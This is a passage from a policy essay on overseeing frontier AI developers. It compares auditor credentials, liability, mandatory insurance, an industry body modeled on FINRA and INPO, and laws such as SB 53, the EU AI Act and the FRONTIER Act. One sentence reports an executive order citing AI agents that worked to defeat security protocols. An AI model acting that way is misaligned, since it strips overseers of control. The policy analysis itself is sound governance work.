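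Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the wording about lawsuits unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Kierans and colleagues recount a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat negligently equipped because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none either. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. A court might likewise expect more of an AI developer than a low standard common in its industry, even if the developer had passed an audit to that standard.

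SB 813 creates a state credential. California's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor has to show to call itself an IVO, and when to suspend or remove one. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency considers whether each applicant has the expertise and independence to use them, but it does not decide how much risk is acceptable. The bill therefore lacks the public goal at the center of Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

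The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors but leaves audits optional for developers. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California must be registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow rules on conflicts of interest, and the agency can deregister those who break them.

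Governor Gavin Newsom soon sought faster and stronger oversight. His order of September 18, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to agents that worked to defeat security protocols. It moved the deadline for the IVO criteria up from January 2028 to May 2027 and the deadline for key work on the register up to December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked for advice by November 16, 2026, on whether the law should place IVOs inside developers' laboratories, require outside verification of developers' safety filings, and require an emergency "kill switch" whose effectiveness outsiders would test.

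Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

Connecticut's pilot is smaller but closer to the original idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the state authorized it in May 2026. Connecticut will set safety outcomes, and independent experts will verify whether products meet them. Companies that volunteer gain a mark of trust to show customers. Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model a month earlier.

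| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Government | Mostly the private body | Nobody on the state's behalf; each IVO proposes its own measures | The state |
| What does a developer gain? | Compliance with the law | Safe harbor for misuse by others | Evidence it can use in court | A mark of trust |

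All three voluntary schemes will tend to attract developers that expect to pass. That is harmless if customers treat a missing certificate as a warning, but the schemes do nothing about a reckless developer whose customers do not care about certification.

Fathom, which has spent two years promoting IVOs, now accepts that catastrophic risks are too serious for participation to be optional. It would keep voluntary certificates for harm to individuals and their property, and it thinks competition among verifiers suits that voluntary tier better than a compulsory one. A federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 takes a similar view of catastrophic risk and would leave much of the regulating to the state. A federal center would license private IVOs to monitor frontier models, and an IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the attorney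 general, who could ask a court to intervene.

### Liability when a company cannot pay

Lawsuits don't require licensing or a regulatory commission, but they deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care and causes harm *h* with probability *p*(*x*). A judgment-proof company, whose assets *W* are less than *h*, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*W* instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and so spends too little on care.

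The gap can be very large. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a next model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $20 billion. A $5 billion precaution that halved the chance would save society $10 billion in expectation, twice its cost, so the developer ought to take it.

The developer, however, would lose only $100 billion in a catastrophe, because that is all it has. Halving the chance of a catastrophe reduces its expected loss by half a percent of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. A board that thought only of shareholders would refuse to spend $5 billion on that.

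The result depends on how much the company is worth. Halving the chance is worth $5 billion to a developer only if it stands to lose at least $1 trillion. A company worth more than that, such as Google's parent, would take the precaution, but many smaller developers would not. Liability therefore gives a large, established developer a much stronger reason to be careful than it gives a start-up that has trained an equally dangerous model. Even the large company would take too little care to prevent a harm of $20 trillion, because that is far more than it could lose.

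Executives care about more than shareholders' money, and presumably would rather not cause a disaster. But if a government relied on their conscience, it would be back to relying on self-regulation.

### How insurers could reduce harm

Insurance might close part of the gap, because an insurer can put up money that the developer does not have. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the most detailed argument for this. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from the policy he recommends. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the research.

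The obvious objection is moral hazard, because people take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Trout accepts this and asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. He starts from the care a company takes without insurance, which may already be too low because the company cannot pay for the worst harms, is racing its rivals, or has overconfident founders. A policy lowers care further, but the insurer then pushes it back up, since it loses money when its clients have accidents. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer raises care by more than the policy lowered it.

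Insurers can push clients to take more care in several ways. They can make clients bear part of each loss, base premiums on each client's precautions, inspect clients, refuse to cover careless ones, and decline to pay claims from clients that broke the policy's terms. An insurer of a frontier developer might, for example, refuse to renew a policy until the developer had better protection for its model weights. Insurers can also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws, both of which may reduce claims.

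Trout expects insurance to do the most good when it covers catastrophes that harm non-customers, because market pressure on developers does little to protect them. He adds that safety research is underfunded partly because competitors share its benefits. This would not deter a single insurer that covered every large developer, since a discovery that made any of them safer would reduce the insurer's losses.

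A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, because most of the benefit would go to the victims. Trout therefore wants a law requiring developers to buy insurance focused on the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. It would also encourage the industry to form one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then lose money when another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to want the others inspected.

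Hadfield and Clark rely on competition among regulators to produce better methods, whereas Trout prefers a monopoly. Critics of insurance have documented that competing insurers underprice risks to win customers. But a mutual also has a weakness, because the developers would own their inspector and could presumably vote down an expensive requirement if they all disliked it.

The plan is also hard to combine with Ball's. If certification protects a developer from claims over misuse, the developer needs no insurance against those claims, and no insurer will care how well it guards against misuse. Trout finds that insurance works best when the law does the opposite and makes a single party liable regardless of fault. A legislature that adopted both proposals would have to decide which harms certification should protect developers from and which harms insurance should cover.

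### Cyber and nuclear insurance

An insurer's incentive to reduce risk depends on how much it could lose. Suppose the law requires the $100 billion developer to buy cover for everything beyond its own assets, up to a total of $1 trillion, so the insurer carries $900 billion. The $5 billion precaution would save the insurer half a percent of that, or $4.5 billion, which it could return as a lower premium. Together with the company's own saving of $0.5 billion, this just pays for the precaution. With $500 billion of cover, the combined saving would be only $3 billion, and the company would still refuse.

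Nothing in the history of insurance suggests that anyone would sell a single company $900 billion of cover. The nearest precedent is nuclear power, where the sums are far smaller. In 2024 the operator of an American nuclear site had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute to a second layer of cover that brought the total to about $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion.

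Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's liability to the amount of insurance available. They observe that this cap does not limit the harm, and the public bears any losses above it. They also see a benefit in such a cap, because a government can offer it in return for rigorous safety practices, much as Ball would offer his safe harbor.

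Even so, the nuclear arrangement is some evidence for Trout's argument. Kierans and colleagues cite a study in which insurers, courts and credit rating agencies increasingly judged nuclear operators by how well they managed risk, not just by whether they met the legal minimum. The second layer works rather like a mutual insurer, since each operator pays for the others' accidents. If AI developers had $16 billion of such cover, halving a 1 percent risk of a full payout would be worth $80 million to the pool. That would pay for a strong team of inspectors, but not for a $5 billion precaution.

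Cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and data theft, is a less encouraging precedent. For years, many insurers set prices from short questionnaires about clients' security, with little evidence about which measures worked. When claims for ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, surged around 2020, insurers raised prices sharply and began to require precautions such as a second step at login. This probably made their clients safer. But insurers learned to do it from several years of heavy losses, and an AI developer's first catastrophe might be too large for them to learn the same way.

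Insurers also lacked information. After a breach, lawyers often discourage a written account of what went wrong, because a plaintiff might obtain it. The insurer then cannot use the incident to improve its advice to other clients. An AI developer facing a lawsuit over a dangerous model would have the same reason to write little down.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff drew on this experience to explain why they doubt that insurers will make AI much safer. Schwarcz had already collected broader evidence with Kenneth Abraham, another scholar of insurance law. According to Trout, the critics' cases include insurers that failed to coordinate and some that encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk.

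Trout could fairly reply that cyber insurers sold modest policies to thousands of clients in a competitive market, whereas his mutual would watch a few developers closely. That answers the complaint about coordination better than the one about ignorance, because a specialist insurer would still have to price an event that has never happened.

Insurers may also stop offering cover. American courts widened manufacturers' liability in the middle of the twentieth century, and by the 1980s, according to Ball, vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities were struggling to find insurance because nobody could predict what juries would award. A government that made catastrophic cover compulsory for AI would need a plan in case no private insurer offered it. It could provide the cover itself, leaving taxpayers to carry the risk, or it could stop developers from releasing models without cover,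 so that the insurers' refusal would in effect ban releases.

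## The case for a compulsory industry body, and the record of such bodies

Under most market schemes, a developer can refuse to take part, and insurers can refuse to cover it. A compulsory industry body would not need anyone's consent. Thomas, a Harvard law student who has held executive posts at technology start-ups, proposed a design for one in April 2026. His argument starts from the disadvantage a developer faces when it takes precautions that its competitors do not. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying it saw little sense in "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its pre-release testing. If every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by meeting it.

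### What Congress would create

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds, based on measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending, to join an industry body. He would give the industry's side of the work to the Frontier Model Forum, which already brings most leading developers together but cannot compel them to do anything.

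Each member would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors the agency had approved. Members' fees would pay for the staff, so the body could offer market salaries. Developers could also lend researchers to the committees that write audit rules. The rules might require outside audits, a minimum testing period before release, and a minimum share of revenue for safety work. Major rules would go through public comment and the agency's review within months. Smaller changes, such as an update to a test for biological risk, could take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them afterward.

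The body could fine a developer that broke the rules, temporarily suspend its model or, in an extreme case, bar it from operating. If the body failed to act, the agency could sue to suspend the model, provided Congress had given it that power. The agency would also make the final decisions on rules and penalties, because the Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to a private group.

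The statute would also shield agreements on testing from antitrust law. Thomas argues that FINRA can coordinate rival brokers without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. Companies can sometimes get narrower protection without a statute. The Department of Justice told seven nuclear plant operators that it would not challenge their plan to share best practices, staff and parts. AI developers might get a similar assurance for sharing test methods, but it would not require any of them to test.

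Thomas also thinks his plan is simpler than Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, where he expects the government to end up duplicating the private regulators' tests. An industry body could audit developers directly or require auditors to follow set procedures. Procedures are easier to verify than outcomes, but a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

Thomas sees a political bargain between the industry's allies, who want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and safety advocates, who want enforceable rules. Neither side can pass a statute alone. The White House accord has probably weakened that bargain since he wrote, because it offers developers a much lighter alternative to compulsory rules, but it leaves the state laws in place.

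### Brokers: FINRA and the SEC

The SEC has governed American financial markets through self-regulatory organizations since 1934. A company can choose which stock exchange to list on, but a brokerage firm must join FINRA or stop trading securities. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, supervision of employees and the treatment of customers. A minor change takes effect when FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, a process that often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and can fine them, order them to repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

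The system has had serious failures. In the early 1990s dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 it emerged that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding the odd eighths in many stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers but had not stopped them. The SEC responded by requiring more varied governing boards, with seats reserved for the public. After Bernie Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

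Thomas thinks an AI body could build in the lessons of these scandals from the start. He would also correct faults that remain, such as FINRA's lack of transparency and its freedom to spend the fines it collects. This is sensible, but a body that improves mainly after scandals is less reassuring for AI, where a failure might cause an epidemic and not just losses to investors.

Despite its ample legal power, the SEC has not always insisted on binding rules either. In 2004 it started a voluntary program that trusted large investment banks to assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the program four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling describes the program in its 2011 report, which looked for lessons in other industries' self-regulation.

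### Nuclear power: grades in a closed room

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police "its own standards of excellence". By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a detailed study of INPO, Joseph Rees collected officials' memories of the years before the accident, when each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterward, the utilities united against what he calls a mutual internal threat, the unsafe plants among them. The book's title refers to the risk that a bad accident at any plant could close all the others.

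The oil spill commission describes how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. They watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator, and they avoided checklists because these encourage box-ticking. INPO then shared useful lessons with the other plants without naming the site.

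Each year, usually in November, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in private and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with top grades. Michael Morris, whose company owned a nuclear station in Michigan, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that INPO was "80 percent more serious" than any other organization he dealt with.

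Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer for plant damage, also charged lower premiums to sites with top grades, which its staff could read at INPO's office. It expected every client to belong to INPO or to show that it had equally good oversight. Membership was voluntary in law, but a utility that wanted affordable insurance had little choice, and no utility had ever tried to leave.

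INPO's hardest test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns then led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting the plant, an INPO panel of industry experts condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Utilities learned from this that INPO had power, but the executives left only after more than three years and a federal shutdown order.

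The industry's performance improved greatly. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, presented in August 2010. A typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91 percent in 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Ellis had an interest in reporting improvement, but others can easily check the shutdown and output figures.

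It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and the two organizations met four times a year. INPO notified the NRC of serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that gave in to INPO may have done so out of fear of the NRC. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC and INPO together, without trying to separate their effects. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

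Safety also made money for nuclear utilities. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. A utility that prevented such shutdowns also sold more electricity, so INPO was often urging its members to do what was already in their financial interest. An AI developer that delays a release for two months of testing may get nothing comparable in return.

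INPO's position is now less secure. Nine companies are taking part in an Energy Department pilot program for new kinds of reactor, but in April 2026 only one belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. One start-up told Camacho that it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended plans for fewer federal inspections by pointing to the industry's safety culture. If both trends continue, the government will rely more on INPO while some newcomers stay outside it. That is a good argument for the compulsory membership that Thomas insists on.

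### Chemicals: what happened to pollution

The chemical industry offers better evidence because many firms never joined its program, Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the program in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

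Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say by how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so.

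King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other firms in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted more toxic chemicals more heavily. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release, and scored each plant on the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

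Firms that polluted more than their sectors' norm were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind its competitors.

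Comparing members with non-members is difficult because firms chose whether to join. If companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the program would look worse than it was. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. A working version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly make it clean up a plant in Louisiana. A change in pollution at the Louisiana plant would then reflect the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants, though that would probably make membership look better than it was.

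The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of reductions.

Membership may have made it easier to get away with polluting. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell careful firms from careless ones. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that federal safety inspectors carried out fewer planned inspections of members than of non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. No recent accident or complaint triggers a planned inspection, so these inspections show most clearly how much an agency trusts a firm.

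Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants at participating firms, depending on the statistical method. Explosions are easy to see and trace, and they cost the owner money, whereas everyday emissions disperse. Even a program without penalties may be able to persuade firms to prevent the harms that would embarrass them most.

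When the Duke Chronicle reported King and Lenox's work in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. It also made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which should have addressed the critics' main complaint. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

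These results have at least two explanations. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes certificates that confirmed a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, without requiring any particular level of emissions. The paper also reports that by 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the program's original requirements, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for the program to add. The first explanation counts against Thomas's idea of having auditors check procedures. An AI body that certified that each developer had a testing process might change very little unless it also checked the test results.

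### How the three fields compare

The table rates each industry, and frontier AI as of December 2026, against the five conditions for successful self-regulation. The entries are judgments, and others might rate some differently.

| Condition | Brokers | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shows soon and people can trace it | Partly; a fraud can run for years | Yes for accidents | Yes for accidents, no for routine emissions | Yes for a chatbot's errors, doubtful for help with a weapon |
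| Those harmed can punish the firm | Yes; clients can leave or sue | Partly; voters can turn against the industry | Partly; neighbors may not know the source | Customers can, strangers mostly cannot |
| Firms share one reputation | Weakly, among more than 3,000 firms | Strongly | Strongly | Partly |
| A public backstop exists | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the NRC | Partly; pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes | Weakly |
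| Outsiders can check compliance | Yes, FINRA's examiners and the SEC | Yes, INPO's teams and the NRC, though the public does not see the grades | Not before 2005, and then mainly management systems | Only in part |

Like nuclear utilities, chemical companies shared a reputation, and their executives put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. But nuclear executives heard grades from INPO inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant, whereas chemical executives had only one another's self-assessments. The nuclear industry also had the NRC, which Rees, as King and Lenox report, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A comparison of three industries cannot prove that inspection and a regulatory backstop made the difference, but it gives little support to relying on reputation alone.

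One broker's misconduct does limited damage to the reputation of others, and FINRA can regulate brokers without much peer pressure because it can put a firm out of business. Thomas's proposed AI body would have the same legal power. It would also have the kind of expert staff that made INPO formidable, if developers agreed to let those experts into their companies.

### Six rivals in one body

About six American developers would probably belong at first, although Thomas allows for a dozen. Some kinds of cooperation are easier in a group that small, because no chief executive could go unnoticed and one or two large members might value the industry's reputation enough to pay more than their share of the cost of protecting it.

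A textbook model shows why an agreement is harder to sustain among more firms. Suppose *n* equal firms keep an agreement that earns them a combined profit of 1 in each round of products. A firm that breaks it takes the whole profit for one round, after which the agreement collapses and no firm earns anything. If firms value the next round's profit at *d* times this round's, keeping the agreement is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) to each firm, and breaking it is worth 1. They will keep it as long as *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.83 for six firms and 0.96 for 26.

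In this model, six AI developers could sustain a costly safety agreement more easily than 26 utilities could, but only if the developers care about later rounds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an existential race for market share, and a developer that expects its next model to decide the race has a low *d*. Its peers' disapproval next year would hardly deter it. A fine or an immediate suspension might, which is the best argument for giving the body legal powers instead of copying INPO.

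Nuclear utilities also had less reason to want each other to fail. Government regulation limited competition between them, and a utility in Michigan gained nothing when a plant in Georgia failed. AI developers sell to the same customers. A serious accident, an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, could turn the public against all of them, but a smaller failure at one company might send its customers to the others. Members might therefore be too eager to condemn a rival, or might informally agree not to scrutinize each other too closely.

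Secrecy would make it hard for an AI industry body to borrow inspectors from its members. INPO could send one utility's engineers into another's plant partly because reactor designs were few and well known. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency for offshore drilling, doubted that oil companies would accept inspectors from their competitors, who might see confidential technology. An AI developer would be even more reluctant to show a competitor's engineers how it trains its models. The body would have to rely on permanent staff, which it could afford. INPO spent $99 million in 2010. A similar budget would pay for about 100 senior AI engineers at $1 million each, and would cost six developers less than $17 million each.

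Having only six firms makes it easier for them to keep a safety agreement, and just as much easier to keep prices high. Nasdaq had far more dealers, and they still avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar for years. Executives who met to agree on testing periods would learn roughly when their rivals planned to release new models. A long minimum testing period would also benefit whichever company already had the best model on sale. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the antitrust protection to published rules that the agency had approved, leaving everything else the members discussed open to prosecution.

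Capture is harder to guard against. The SEC requires independent directors to hold a majority on FINRA's board. If all six developers had seats, as Thomas proposes, an AI body would need at least seven independent directors to meet the same standard. INPO had no independent majority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of utility executives with an advisory council of 9 to 15 members, mostly from outside the industry. But a separate federal regulator inspected the same plants, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still questioned whether an industry-funded organization could be impartial.

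When an industry body both lobbies and writes safety standards, the standards can end up weak, as they did in the oil industry. According to the oil spill commission, the American Petroleum Institute did both, and an industry representative complained that its standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The Interior Department often adopted those standards as federal regulations, so the public rules were weak too. INPO, by contrast, is not allowed to advocate for nuclear power. If the Frontier Model Forum wrote the rules for AI, it would need the same restriction.

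Thomas is less worried that established developers would write rules to keep out newcomers. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the added cost of compliance would be unlikely to stop a start-up. But a rule can also forbid a way of doing business. Suppose four of the six developers sold access to their models and the other two let anyone download theirs. The four could vote for safeguards that only a company controlling access could provide. Such a rule might be justified on safety grounds and still benefit the companies that voted for it. The agency would have to decide whether to approve it.

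Having so few members would also make the strongest penalty, suspension, difficult to use. When FINRA bars a broker, the broker's clients can choose among thousands of others. Suspending one of six leading AI models could disrupt many thousands of businesses in a day, and perhaps government departments. The body could make the threat more believable by suspending only the newly released model, so that customers could go back to the previous one while the developer finished its tests.

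## The case for public regulation

Thomas's industry body would depend on a public agency with the power to overrule it. Supporters of public regulation want an agency or a legislature to write the rules and punish breaches directly.

Advocates of public regulation begin with consent. People who use a chatbot accept some of its risks and can stop using it, but someone who falls ill in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help never accepted that risk and may never have heard of the model. Drivers also endanger strangers, but elected governments set the speed limits and can change them. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. This shows support for having rules but gives little guidance on which rules to choose.

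Some harms are also irreversible. A developer can switch off a faulty chatbot within hours, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and nobody can recall a virus once it has been released. Suppose another month of testing costs society $2 billion in delayed benefits and has one chance in 1,000 of preventing $10 trillion of harm. The month is worth $10 billion, five times its cost. If the chance is one in 100,000, the month is worth only $100 million, and the developer should release the model. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. Delay can also lead to deaths if a better model would have found a treatment sooner.

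The last argument for public regulation is that a law binds every competitor at once. Thomas wants membership of his industry body to be compulsory for the same reason. Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). But an American law cannot ensure universal compliance, because it cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, reports that one Chinese model was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a performance index. A country can still regulate foreign developers that sell there, as the European Union does.

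In their 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought that governments would also need to arrange for safety standards and keep them current, make developers register and report so that officials could follow AI development, and enforce the standards. For enforcement, they considered fines and a licensing system, under which a developer would need permission to release a model or perhaps even to train one. They also warned against stifling innovation. Since then, governments have adopted much of the reporting and some of the standards and fines, but very little licensing.

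### From published plans to prohibition

The options below are ordered from weakest to strongest. Several apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's power.

| Option | Who must do what | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and incident reports (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million for a repeat | SB 53 in force since January 1, 2026; RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
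| Assessed risk management (EU AI Act) | Developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents to the EU's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Audits with a power to suspend (FRONTIER Act) | Large developers hire auditors; the largest also hire a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill before the House of Representatives |
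| Approval before training or release | Developers wait for an agency's permission | Refusal, and a fine for going ahead anyway | Proposals only in the United States |
| Prohibition (Sanders and Casar) | Nobody builds "superintelligence" | Depends on the final text | Announced in September 2026 |

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can also seek a fine if a company breaks its own safety framework, which makes the framework legally binding. But the company still writes the framework, so the law may reward developers for making few or vague promises. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers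 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee them.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe how they handle them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behavior, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

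A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. A developer that signs it sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose much larger fines than California can. A company with $20 billion in worldwide sales could owe $600 million.

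### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It developed from a discussion draft they had released in June. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and its risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
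- A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed private verifier, or IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

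The IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit large risks. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $20 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. Most of the benefits might go to customers, while strangers who never agreed to the risk would bear much of the harm. People who favor public regulation because they think such risks require the public's consent have reason to object to this test.

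The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward, whereas the June draft relied on the attorney general asking a court to step in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

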